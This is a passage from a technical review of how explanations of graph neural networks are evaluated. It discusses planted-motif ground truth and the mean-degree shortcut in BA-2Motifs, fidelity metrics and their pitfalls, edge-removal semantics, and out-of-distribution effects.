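The ground truth can change with the model. In a version with three colours, the gradients for a node with mostly red neighbours no longer marked edges to blue or green neighbours as negative. With several classes, the model can collect positive evidence for each colour separately, without counting one colour against another. An evaluator who reused the two-colour ground truth would penalise a correct explanation.

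On Infection, He and colleagues trained a four-layer GNN, again with perfect test accuracy. They then used the model's gradients to search for the most relevant path through its layers. An exact search recovered 99% of the planted paths, and an earlier approximate method recovered 91%. The 99% recovery is good evidence that the model uses the planted paths, so when the approximate method missed one, the error was probably in the method.

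*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that in tests by Faber and colleagues, gradient methods had mixed results and GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did poorly. No method did well on all three benchmarks.

### The mean-degree shortcut

The most direct evidence against the premise of a unique label rule comes from BA-2Motifs itself. Its base graphs are trees, so each graph of 25 nodes has 25 edges if it contains a cycle and 26 if it contains a house. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the mean degree is

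$$\frac{2 \times 25}{25} = 2.00 \quad \text{(cycle)}, \qquad \frac{2 \times 26}{25} = 2.08 \quad \text{(house)}$$

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, measured the mean degrees and found exactly these values, with no variation within either class. Any threshold between them classifies every graph correctly.

The study used four datasets, all with motifs attached to Barabási–Albert base graphs. In BA2grid, the task is to detect whether a graph contains a three-by-three grid. In GridHouse, it is to detect whether a graph contains both a grid and a house or only one of them. In HouseColors, it is to detect whether the graph contains green or blue houses. Mean degree separates the classes in BA-2Motifs, BA2grid and GridHouse, but in HouseColors it ranges from 2.03 to 2.35 for both classes.

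Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures. GIN (graph isomorphism network) sums the states of a node's neighbours and passes the result through a small neural network. GC (graph convolution) applies separate learned weights to a node's own state and to its neighbours' states. GESN (graph echo state network) applies the same step repeatedly, using message-passing weights that are carefully initialised and never trained. They held back 20% of each dataset for testing and selected each model by cross-validation on the rest. The best model of each architecture reached perfect accuracy on all four datasets.

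They then ran explainers on these models and scored the results by AUROC over nodes, once against the planted motif and once against a second reference based on degree. The second reference consists of all nodes with more than three edges, because these pull the mean up. Few of them belong to the motif. A house node has two or three edges within the house, and only one of the five also has the edge to the base. The results for BA-2Motifs were:

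| Explainer | Reference | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | motif | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Integrated Gradients | high-degree nodes | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.958 |
| CAM | motif | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| CAM | high-degree nodes | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.965 |

With Integrated Gradients, the explanations for GIN match the motif perfectly but do worse than chance on the high-degree nodes. The explanations for GESN match the high-degree nodes perfectly but score only 0.776 on the motif. An evaluator who tested Integrated Gradients only on GESN, and only against the motif, would have called it a mediocre explainer.

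The score of 0.776 isn't evidence that GESN partly relies on the motif, either, because ranking nodes by degree alone would give an AUROC of roughly 0.75 against the motif. Nearly two-thirds of the nodes in a tree of this kind have just one edge, and every motif node has at least two, so this ranking would put most motif nodes above most base nodes.

HouseColors serves as a control because mean degree doesn't help classify its graphs. Integrated Gradients and CAM scored at least 0.947 against the motif on it for all three architectures, so GESN's lower scores elsewhere don't come from a general incompatibility with these explainers. The control is imperfect because HouseColors is the only one of the four datasets with informative node features, and a model may be able to solve it from colour without detecting the house shape.

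Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the mean-degree rule while GIN and GC mostly learned the intended one. They infer each model's rule from Integrated Gradients and CAM, so the conclusion fails if those explainers misrepresent the model. They also set GNNExplainer aside because its scores were mostly closer to random than to those of the other two explainers. In doing so, they infer from low overlap that the explainer is bad, an inference that their own results call into question.

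The results for GC are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. On BA-2Motifs, its scores rise under the degree reference with both explainers, from 0.893 to 0.958 and from 0.843 to 0.965. On GridHouse, GIN and GC both score 1.0 against the high-degree nodes with Integrated Gradients, but both score higher against the motif with CAM. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients tends to favour high-degree nodes when node features carry no information. If so, the Integrated Gradients result for GESN is also weaker evidence, and the CAM result matters more.

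The difference between GESN and GIN on BA-2Motifs is still hard to explain if both learned the same rule, because the explainer, the data and the accuracy are the same. But the study describes only one selected model per architecture, so it can't show whether GIN would learn the motif again from a different random start. It also didn't alter any graphs to see whether the predictions followed the motif or the degree.

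### The case for keeping ground truth

Researchers who develop other kinds of tests still use planted motifs to check them. Wu and colleagues, who proposed a generation-based test, and Fang and colleagues, who proposed a robustness-based one, reason that the motifs determine the class, so they should rank good explanations above bad ones.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) relies on a similar argument. For datasets without ground truth, it introduces a score that combines whether an explanation is sufficient for the prediction with whether it is necessary. To justify the score, it compares the score's rankings with those from F1 and accuracy against planted or annotated subgraphs on three datasets, and finds strong positive rank correlations. It concludes that the score can substitute for ground truth on datasets that lack it.

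The argument works if the model uses most of the motif. Leaving out an edge that the model ignores then lowers every faithful explainer's recall by about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The argument fails when the model uses only a small part of the motif, as in the triangle example, or something else entirely. If the model counts edges, a good score should give different results from a comparison with the planted motifs, and a high correlation between the two would be a reason to distrust the score.

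Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent argument for annotations in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. They study self-interpretable GNNs, which select an explanatory subgraph as part of making a prediction. When such a model processes its own explanation, it may select different edges. Tai and colleagues lower the scores of these unstable edges. Across four models and four datasets, this raised AUROC against the annotations in all 16 cases, but it had a mixed effect on fidelity, which measures how the output changes when only the explanation remains. For one model on Mutagenicity, AUROC rose from 91.7% to 93.1%, while the share of predictions that changed rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

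They attribute the mixed results to redundant edges and to the distribution shift when a model sees an altered graph, and count the change as an improvement. In effect, this gives reliable annotations more weight than fidelity. They accept that AUROC is valid only if the annotations are reliable, and state that independent work has verified that all four datasets, including BA-2Motifs, match the reasoning of self-interpretable GNNs. The GESN results show that verifying a dataset for some models doesn't make it safe for every architecture.

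Faithfulness metrics aren't an easy replacement for ground truth. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another. According to *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, self-explainable GNNs can achieve the lowest possible error while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels, and most faithfulness metrics can miss this. Dropping ground truth would therefore remove one of the few references that don't depend on the model's response to altered graphs.

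### What high and low recall support

Recall depends on both the model and the explainer. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of explainer on BA-2Motifs, depending on what the model learned.

| Explainer | Model detects the whole motif | Model counts edges |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model faithfully | high recall | low recall |
| Returns any cycle it finds, whatever the model | high recall | high recall |
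| Returns arbitrary edges | low recall | low recall |

High recall shows that the explainer returned the planted motif. Before treating it as evidence that the explainer is faithful, the evaluator must rule out the case in the middle row, for example by showing that model-free baselines do worse and that recall drops when the network is untrained. If both hold, high recall is evidence that the model uses the motif and that the explainer detects this, because a match would otherwise be unlikely.

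Low recall alone doesn't show whether the explainer missed the motif or the model learned a different rule. Attributing it to the explainer requires independent evidence that the model uses the whole motif, which He and colleagues' linear model comes close to providing. Fontanesi and colleagues instead take a low score as a sign that GESN learned another rule, an inference that requires independent evidence that the explainer is faithful.

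Comparing two explainers on the same model doesn't avoid the problem, because if that model counts edges, the explainer with higher recall may be the less faithful one.

### From the model to the phenomenon

An overlap test uses a known fact about the data to evaluate an explanation of the model. Scientists often want to do the reverse and use an explanation of the model to learn a fact about the world. For example, a chemist may hope that explaining an accurate classifier will reveal what makes molecules mutagenic.

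Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect accuracy and faithfulness can't justify this step. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

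Networks trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays illustrate the problem. They partly relied on the markers that label the left or right side of the image, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations correctly highlighted these markers. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

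That failure was detectable because the markers stopped predicting the disease elsewhere. Oh and Jin then consider a proxy that predicts the disease in every population available for testing, such as the way technicians position sick patients. A model that relies on positioning would make the same predictions in all of these populations as one that relies on signs of the disease, so further testing on them could not tell the two models apart. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one could. Finding or creating such a case requires knowledge of the phenomenon that neither the model nor its explanation provides.

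Even when a model uses no false proxy, a faithful explanation of it may not describe the actual mechanism, because two models can compute the same function in different ways. Only one of them might mirror that mechanism, even if both have perfect accuracy and perfectly faithful explanations. Oh and Jin argue that building known causes into the model's architecture doesn't solve this, because the structure then comes from the researcher's assumptions and not from the explanation. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that outside theory or experiments support them.

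The argument concerns claims about mechanisms, so it doesn't apply to prediction or debugging. It does apply to checks against expert annotations, because agreement with an annotation confirms an explanation only if we assume the model already follows the pattern the expert marked.

### Checking that a model uses the motif

Because BA-2Motifs is synthetic, an evaluator can test which rule the model follows by creating a graph in which the motif and the mean degree indicate different classes. Changing the size of the graphs isn't enough. With a tree as the base, a graph of $N$ nodes with the cycle motif has $N$ edges and a mean degree of exactly 2, while one with the house motif has a mean degree of $2 + 2/N$, so mean degree still separates the classes at every size.

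Adding one edge to the base of every cycle graph removes the difference in mean degree between the classes, because graphs in both classes then have 26 edges and a mean degree of 2.08. A model that detects houses should still classify every graph correctly, as long as the added edge doesn't create a house. A model that relies on mean degree would classify every cycle graph as a house graph and fall to 50% accuracy on a balanced test set.

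A model might also fail because it has never seen a base graph with a cycle. To check for this, the evaluator can add the same edge and remove a node's only edge. The graph is at least as unusual as before, but it has 25 edges again. If the model errs on the 26-edge version but not on this one, the edge count is the likely cause.

Such a test examines the model the evaluator wants to explain, whereas balancing the training data produces a new model. Balancing suits benchmark designers, who can choose what to train, and it is the approach behind the fluoride-and-carbonyl data. Neither remedy covers shortcuts that nobody has thought of. For example, a model trained on data with balanced edge counts could still detect the triangle instead of the whole house.

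Training several architectures, each from several random seeds, can reveal unknown shortcuts. If equally accurate models consistently yield different explanations under the same explainer, the data probably allow more than one rule. Fontanesi and colleagues recommend comparing architectures for this reason. Agreement is less informative, since all the models may have found the same shortcut. Each architecture needs several seeds because differences between individual runs could otherwise be mistaken for differences between architectures.

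Transparent models show directly which rules the data permit. In DT+GNN, each node has one of a small number of states, and its next state depends on its current state and on how many neighbours are in each state. Müller and colleagues first train this model with small neural networks inside it. For each network, they then record the inputs and outputs, fit a decision tree to them, and prune branches that don't help accuracy. On BA-2Motifs, pruning reduced the trees from an average of 141 decision nodes to 13, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

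The rules are often simpler than the planted patterns suggest. On BA-Shapes, the model starts by finding nodes with at most three edges, because the base graph is denser than the houses. On PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 enzymes and non-enzymes, the model counts the protein's parts of certain structural types and ignores how they connect. It matches the accuracy of an ordinary GIN there, at about 70%. No subgraph is the natural explanation for such a rule, so an overlap score would be hard to interpret with any annotation.

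DT+GNN's trees fit poorly when nodes have many input features, and on Mutagenicity the pruned model reaches 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for GIN. More importantly, another GNN trained on the same data may have learned a different rule. But DT+GNN does give the evaluator a specific shortcut to test for. If DT+GNN solves a dataset by counting nodes with few edges, the evaluator can build graphs in which that count no longer predicts the label and run the original GNN on them.

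## Removal-based tests: computing fidelity and where it misleads

Removal-based tests don't need a planted motif or expert annotation, so they can be used on datasets where nobody knows the right explanation. If the explanation contains what the model relies on, deleting it from the graph should change the prediction, and deleting the rest of the graph should not.

### Fid+ and Fid-

Let $f(G)_c$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$ on graph $G$, where $c$ is the class it predicts for the full graph. Let $G_S$ be the explanatory subgraph and $G \setminus G_S$ its complement. For one graph, the two fidelity scores are

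$$\text{Fid}^+ = f(G)_c - f(G \setminus G_S)_c, \qquad \text{Fid}^- = f(G)_c - f(G_S)_c$$

and the evaluator averages each over the test graphs. A high Fid+ means that the prediction depends on the explanation. A low Fid- means that the explanation is enough to preserve the prediction.

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines both scores and also gives versions that use only the predicted label $\hat{y}$. Over $N$ test graphs, these amount to the share of predictions that change:

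$$\text{Fid}^+_{\text{label}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus G_{S,i}) = \hat{y}(G_i)], \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\text{label}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(G_{S,i}) = \hat{y}(G_i)]$$

Suppose a model gives the class "house" a probability of 0.95 on the full graph, 0.40 on the explanation alone and 0.30 on the graph without the explanation. Then Fid+ is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 and Fid- is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The prediction depends on the explanation, but the explanation alone preserves less than half of the original probability.

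The label versions can give very different scores. With two classes, 0.40 and 0.30 are both below one half, so the prediction changes in both cases and both scores are 1. With three classes, 0.40 may still be the highest probability, for instance if the others are 0.35 and 0.25. Fid- then falls from 1, its worst value, to 0, its best, although the probability of "house" is the same, and Fid+ is still 1.

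Papers also differ on whether to keep the sign of the change. Amara and colleagues take the absolute difference when they measure the probability of the model's own prediction. If deleting the edges an explainer returns raises that probability from 0.70 to 0.95, the signed Fid+ is −0.25 and the absolute one is 0.25. Under the absolute version, an explainer therefore gets credit for returning edges that count against the prediction.

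Amara and colleagues also define a version that uses the true label instead of the predicted one and records whether the prediction changes between correct and incorrect. The two label versions agree on graphs that the model classifies correctly, but on a misclassified graph, only the predicted-label version counts a change from one wrong class to another. The predicted-label version is the right one for testing faithfulness.

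### The characterization score

Reporting two numbers makes it awkward to rank explainers, so Amara and colleagues combine them into a weighted harmonic mean, which they call the characterization score:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}^-}}$$

With equal weights, the example gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.65 \times 0.45}{0.65 + 0.45} \approx 0.53$$

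A harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low, so an explanation scores well only if the prediction depends on it and it is enough by itself. With the label versions, the same example scores 0 with two classes and 1 with three.

The formula uses averages over the whole test set, which can hide what happens on individual graphs. Suppose Fid+ and Fid- are both 1 for half of an explainer's outputs and both 0 for the other half. Both averages are 0.5, so the characterization score is also 0.5, even though each explanation would get 0 if scored separately.

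### GraphXAI's unfaithfulness

The GraphXAI library measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves when only the explanation remains. Agarwal and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

$$\text{GEF} = 1 - e^{-\text{KL}(f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S))}, \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The exponential converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, on which lower is better.

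With two classes, the example compares (0.95, 0.05) on the full graph with (0.40, 0.60) on the explanation:

$$\text{KL} = 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.40} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.60} \approx 0.70, \qquad \text{GEF} = 1 - e^{-0.70} \approx 0.50$$

The explainers tested in GraphXAI had an average unfaithfulness score of 0.75 on graphs with planted house motifs. In a two-class model, that corresponds to a fall in predicted probability from 0.95 to about 0.19.

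The faithfulness score is related to Fid- and covers only half of what faithfulness might mean, because it never tests what happens when the explanation is removed. With more than two classes, it also changes when probability moves between classes the model did not predict, which does not affect Fid-.

### Swapped names

Some papers swap the definitions of Fid+ and Fid-. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) defines Fid+ by keeping only the explanation and Fid- by removing it, but leaves the characterization formula unchanged. A perfect explanation therefore gets a characterization score of 0, while one that the model ignores, and that leads to a different prediction by itself, gets 1. This may be a slip in the formulas, since the paper's description of fidelity matches the usual convention. Its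 main results are based on a different score.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also reverses the names, and it describes curves instead of single values. Its Fidelity+ starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scored features, and its Fidelity- removes edges in order of importance. A faster change is better for both, whereas a low Fid- is better under the usual definition. Other papers avoid the signs and call the two scores "fidelity" and "inverse fidelity". Before comparing published numbers, readers should check which graph goes into the model and whether a high or low score is better.

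### Why necessity and sufficiency come apart

Amara and colleagues call an explanation necessary if the prediction changes without it, and sufficient if it leads to the prediction by itself. When a graph contains the same evidence twice, a correct explanation can be sufficient without being necessary.

Suppose a model gives the class "house" a probability of 0.95 if the graph contains at least one complete house and 0.05 otherwise, and applies this rule reliably even to graph fragments. The table lists scores for four explanations of a graph with two houses.

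| Explanation | Probability on explanation alone | Probability without it | Fid+ | Fid- | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One house | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both houses | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 |
| One edge from each house | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Two edges outside the houses | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Deleting one house doesn't change the prediction because the other one remains. A complete house therefore does no better than two irrelevant edges on Fid+ and the characterization score, although a person would find it a good explanation. Deleting one edge from each house destroys both, so those two edges are necessary, but they don't show which pattern the model detects.

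The pattern reverses if the model requires two pieces of evidence together, such as fluoride and a carbonyl group in the same molecule. An explanation containing only the carbonyl group then gets a high Fid+, because the prediction fails without that group, and a high Fid-, because the group isn't enough on its own. The two scores together can show how the model combines its evidence, and averaging them loses that information.

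Redundancy also occurs in real data. In *Zorro*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) found GNN predictions with several disjoint explanations, each sufficient alone. Amara and colleagues found that most explainers had a Fid- near 0 on ten real node-classification datasets, but only three of twelve reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. Redundancy would produce this result, since a web page or a scientific paper may have many neighbours that all point to the same class. Explainers that miss part of the evidence would also produce it, and the scores don't distinguish between these two causes.

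### Choices that change the score

*FlowX* (2022) points out that smaller explanations tend to have a lower Fid+ and a higher Fid-. Returning the whole graph as the explanation gives a Fid- of exactly 0 and a Fid+ equal to the difference between the model's output on the full graph and its output on an empty one.

One solution is to fix the number of edges in the explanation. Amara and colleagues test eight sizes from 1 to 100 edges and use 10 as the default. Another is to plot fidelity against sparsity, or to average it over several sparsities. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a different survey from the 2020 one with the same main title, argues that the same sparsity affects different graphs differently. At a sparsity of 0.77, an explanation of a 26-edge graph keeps six edges, enough for a six-edge house, but an explanation of a 13-edge graph keeps only three.

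*GStarX* (2022) builds size into the score. With $|g|/|G|$ as the explanation's share of the graph, it computes

$$m_1 = \text{Fid}^+ \left(1 - \frac{|g|}{|G|}\right), \qquad m_2 = \text{Fid}^- \, \frac{|g|}{|G|}$$

and takes the harmonic mean of $(1 + m_1)/2$ and $(1 - m_2)/2$. An empty explanation and the whole graph both score exactly 0.5, so neither extreme has an advantage. But the scale is easy to misread. As long as Fid- isn't negative, the score can't exceed 0.67. If the explanation in the worked example has six of 26 edges, it gets 0.55, which sounds similar to its characterization score of 0.53 but is only slightly better than returning nothing. *GStarX* also reports each method's best score over eight sparsities. This favours methods whose results vary widely with size, unless the random baseline gets the same eight attempts.

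An evaluator can compute fidelity with hard or soft masks. A hard mask keeps or deletes each edge. A soft mask multiplies each edge by its importance score, and the complement uses one minus that score. If an explainer gives every edge a score of 0.5, the explanation and its complement are the same graph, so Fid+ equals Fid-. Soft masks suit GNNExplainer because it optimises the model's output on a softly masked graph. Rounding the mask to a hard one changes the model's input, so the model may no longer produce the output that GNNExplainer optimised.

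**Isolated nodes.** Deleting edges can leave nodes with no connections, and the evaluator must decide whether to keep them. If the edge-counting model from the BA-2Motifs example used a mean readout, it would output 75/25 = 3.00 for a 25-node cycle graph and 77/25 = 3.08 for a house graph, and a threshold of 3.04 would separate them. When the explanation is the house, dropping the 20 other nodes gives 17/5 = 3.40, and the model predicts "house". Keeping them gives 37/25 = 1.48, and it predicts "cycle". For the same explanation and model, the label version of Fid- is therefore 0 if the isolated nodes are dropped and 1 if they are kept.

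Some evaluators remove nodes by overwriting their features and leaving the graph structure alone. Yuan and colleagues set the features of removed nodes to zero when they compute fidelity, as SubgraphX does when it searches for explanations. But zero isn't always neutral. Funke and colleagues describe a model that adds up the features of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is at least 0. Replacing all the features with zeros gives a total of 0 and a prediction of class 1, so an empty explanation looks sufficient. Changing just one of those zeros to −1 changes the prediction.

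The same thing happens whenever a model has a default class. The readable model DT+GNN predicts "cycle" on BA-2Motifs unless it finds enough house nodes, so an empty explanation would get a perfect Fid- on every cycle graph.

A fidelity score means little until the evaluator has also scored random subgraphs of the same size. In the original edge-counting model, which uses a sum readout and a threshold of 76, a house graph gives 77. Deleting any edge lowers this to 75 or less, which changes the prediction to "cycle". The planted house therefore gets a label-based Fid+ of 1, as does any random set of six edges, so the score isn't evidence that the model detects houses. On cycle graphs, no deletion changes the prediction. Every explainer that returns some but not all of the edges would therefore average 0.5 for both Fid+ and Fid- on a balanced test set.

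In some published results, fidelity scores barely separate explanation methods from baselines that ignore the model. When Agarwal and colleagues scored explanations made of node features, the plain gradient method was the most faithful, but it beat random features by only 0.001. In the comparison by Amara and colleagues, three methods had a Fid+ above 0.6, and one of them returned the edges closest to the target node without using the model. Deleting those edges cuts the node off from its neighbours, which is likely to change the prediction whatever the model has learned. A fair control for node classification should therefore include nearby edges as well as random ones.

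### Two meanings of "removing an edge"

Once the subgraph is fully specified, the evaluator must still choose how to remove its edges. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two operations. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, such as node degrees. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets the message sent along it to zero, leaving the weights on the other messages unchanged.

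Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 3 and 6 from its three neighbours and gets 4. We then remove the edges that carry the two 3s. Under structural deletion, only one neighbour is left, so its message has a weight of 1 and the result rises to 6. Under message suppression, the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3, so the result falls to 2.

Many architectures have weights of this kind. GCN (graph convolutional network) divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. GATv2, a graph attention network, learns to weight each of a node's neighbours and scales the weights to sum to 1. In both architectures, deleting an edge changes the weights on the remaining messages.

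Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if a model meets three conditions:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the aggregate.
- The weight on a message doesn't depend on which other edges exist.
- The readout uses only the final node states.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the first layer computes the same messages. The surviving messages have the same weights and the suppressed ones add nothing, so every node ends the layer in the same state. The same argument applies to the next layer. GIN, which sums its messages without weights, meets the conditions. Averaging fails the first condition because suppressed messages still count in the denominator. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two violations can cancel out in contrived architectures.

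#### Testing whether the choice matters

An explainer that alters the graph also has to choose one of the two operations. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients that scale the edges up from 0 to 1. One version scales them before the model computes its degree or attention weights, which corresponds to structural deletion. The other scales the finished messages, which corresponds to suppression. The evaluation scores each version's edge ranking under both operations.

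The score is the area under a curve that extends Fid+. To plot the curve, the evaluator removes the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and records the fall in the logit of the predicted class (the raw output before conversion to a probability). The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets and three architectures, with ten random seeds at each of four depths and up to 50 test graphs per model. Eleven combinations of a dataset with GCN or GATv2 remained after one dataset was dropped because the models nearly always predicted the same class on it.

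In nine of the 11 combinations, each ranking had the larger area when tested with the operation used to build it. The table shows three of these nine and the two exceptions. A positive number means the ranking built with the test's own operation had the larger area.

| Dataset and architecture | Advantage under structural deletion | Advantage under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
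| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

BA-MultiShapes plants combinations of several motifs, and the Synth-Dist task is to determine how far apart two houses are. Because the curve covers only half of the edges, an area difference of 0.892 means an average difference of about 1.8 logits, which is large enough to matter. On all nine datasets with GIN, the two operations agreed to within 0.00001 logits, as expected from the proof. This control makes it unlikely that a programming error caused the differences elsewhere.

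An explainer can therefore win a comparison because its developers and the evaluator happened to remove edges in the same way. GNNExplainer is exposed to this problem because its implementation in the PyTorch Geometric library masks messages after the model has computed their weights, whereas many evaluations delete edges from the graph. Di Mauro and colleagues scored the same GNNExplainer rankings both ways. The results differed in seven of the 11 combinations, but not always in favour of the matching operation. When they also built a structural version of GNNExplainer, each version won under its own operation in only four combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related rankings, so the evidence of this problem is less clear for GNNExplainer than for Integrated Gradients.

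The result also depends on which output the evaluator measures. For GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs with GCN, message suppression gave a larger area than structural deletion with logits (by 0.363) but a smaller one with probabilities (by 0.029). The unit of removal is another hidden setting. Deleting only one of the two directed edges that make up a connection leaves messages flowing the other way. When the evaluation treated each pair of edges as a unit, the ranking that did the same scored best in all 11 combinations.

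The choice of operation depends on the question. Structural deletion suits a chemist who asks whether a molecule would get a different prediction without a certain bond, while suppression suits a developer who asks whether the model uses the information passed along that bond. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the operation, the output, the target class and the unit of removal, and testing both operations when the question doesn't determine which to use. Suppression leaves the graph intact, but it doesn't avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because it can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training.

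### When the remaining graph is unlike the training data

A classifier learns to separate the classes on complete graphs, so its training doesn't determine what it should output for six edges cut out of a graph. For example, the molecules in the training set obey valence rules, which a molecule with several bonds deleted may break. Wu and colleagues argue that the model's output on such out-of-distribution (OOD) graphs can be close to arbitrary, and that evaluators then mistake it for a measure of the explanation's quality.

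In their example from TR3, which has three kinds of motif, the trained GNN correctly classified one graph as "house". When they gave it only the planted house, the probability of "house" was 0.21, below the one-third that guessing would give. A different subgraph of the same input got 0.70, so Fid- rates it as a much better explanation than the planted house, even though it contains less of the information that identifies the class.

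The same problem appears across whole datasets. On TR3, the ground-truth subgraphs averaged 0.438 and the full graphs 0.958. On the superpixel digits, the figures were 0.408 and 0.982. The full-graph figures match the models' accuracies exactly, so they may be shares of correct predictions rather than average probabilities, but the gap is large either way. An explainer that always returned the planted motif would have a Fid- of about 0.52 on TR3, almost as bad as the 0.55 in the worked example.

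In three other TR3 graphs, Wu and colleagues varied how many of the ground-truth edges they gave the model. The probability of the correct class stayed at 100% in one graph and at 0% in the other two, so it can't be used to rank explanations of these graphs by how many ground-truth edges they contain.

#### Effects on the ranking of explainers

Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers by the model's output on their explanations alone, and compared this with a ranking by precision against the ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.011 on TR3 and −0.142 on the digits, so the removal-based ranking was essentially unrelated to precision. The results for the digits show how far apart the two can be:

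| Explainer | Probability on explanation alone | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Screening | 32.2% | 19.5% |
| PGMExplainer | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| Gradient | 17.6% | 33.0% |
| GNNExplainer | 17.0% | 57.8% |
| GradCAM | 16.9% | 31.4% |
| CXPlain | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Causal Screening adds edges one at a time according to their effect on the output, and CXPlain scores a feature by leaving it out. PGMExplainer came second even though almost none of its edges belonged to the digit, while GNNExplainer had by far the highest precision but came fourth.

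On TR3, Wu and colleagues found that the model classified many different fragments as cycles. At least two explainers had the same average score, 33.07%. Any explainer would score about that if the model classified every fragment as a cycle, because roughly a third of the graphs are cycle graphs. The score would then depend only on the mix of classes in the test set, not on the explainer.

Precision is an imperfect measure, since the model may not use the planted motif. TR3 attaches motifs to trees, just as BA-2Motifs does, so edge counts may separate some of its classes too. A model that counted edges would also classify every small fragment as a cycle. The TR3 results show that the model's output on a fragment is a poor guide to whether the fragment contains the planted motif, but they don't prove that the model recognises houses in full graphs and fails only on fragments.

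Without using ground truth, Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the GNN's internal representations of the movie-review training graphs. The average log-likelihood under this model was 35.3 for full graphs and 24.0 for random subgraphs, so the subgraphs were unusual compared with the training graphs.

Yet the removal-based test did fairly well on this dataset. The explanations alone kept an average probability between 89% and 96%, and the ranking of explainers had a correlation of 0.657 with the choices of human volunteers. The test could still go wrong on single reviews, such as a negative one for which an explanation containing "weak" and "n't funny" scored only 0.385. An unusual input doesn't always lead to an arbitrary output, so evaluators can't assume that the test fails everywhere, or that success on one dataset means it will work on another.

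#### How the error affects each score

Computing Fid- usually changes the graph more than computing Fid+. If an explanation contains six of a graph's 26 edges, Fid- requires deleting the other 20, while Fid+ requires deleting only those six. But even a small deletion can create a graph that never occurs in the data, such as a tree with four isolated nodes left over from the house.

The direction of the error depends on what the model outputs for unfamiliar graphs. If it tends to predict another class, Fid- gets worse and Fid+ gets better, so a good explanation may look insufficient and an irrelevant one may look necessary. If it tends to predict the same class as it did originally, as with cycle graphs on TR3, Fid- looks excellent for any fragment and Fid+ stays near zero even for the right one. Balanced averages can hide both errors, so it helps to report fidelity separately for each class.

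### What a low score can mean

In the worked example, the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.40 when only the explanation remained. The explanation may have left out evidence the model needs, or it may contain all of that evidence and the model may have responded to a cut-down graph unlike those it was trained on. The evaluator sees only the total fall of 0.55 and can't tell how much each cause contributed. The same doubt applies to a high Fid+, because deleting the explanation also produces an unusual graph.

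Comparing the explanation with random subgraphs of the same size helps somewhat, because they are strange too. If random subgraphs also bring the probability down to 0.40, the score is no evidence in favour of the explainer. If they bring it down to 0.05, the explanation probably contains something the model uses. But the comparison is fair only if the random subgraphs are strange in the same way. Six random edges usually form several disconnected pieces, while a house is one connected piece, and that difference alone may change the model's output. Random connected subgraphs are a better control, although they can still differ from the explanation in node degrees or, for molecules, in whether they are chemically possible.

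No control of this kind recovers the output the model would have given if the fragment had been part of a normal graph. Other tests are designed to estimate that output more closely by filling in the rest of the graph with a generative model, removing only a small random part of the rest, or training the model further so that cut-down graphs are no longer unlike its training data.

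## Generation-based tests: filling in the rest of the graph

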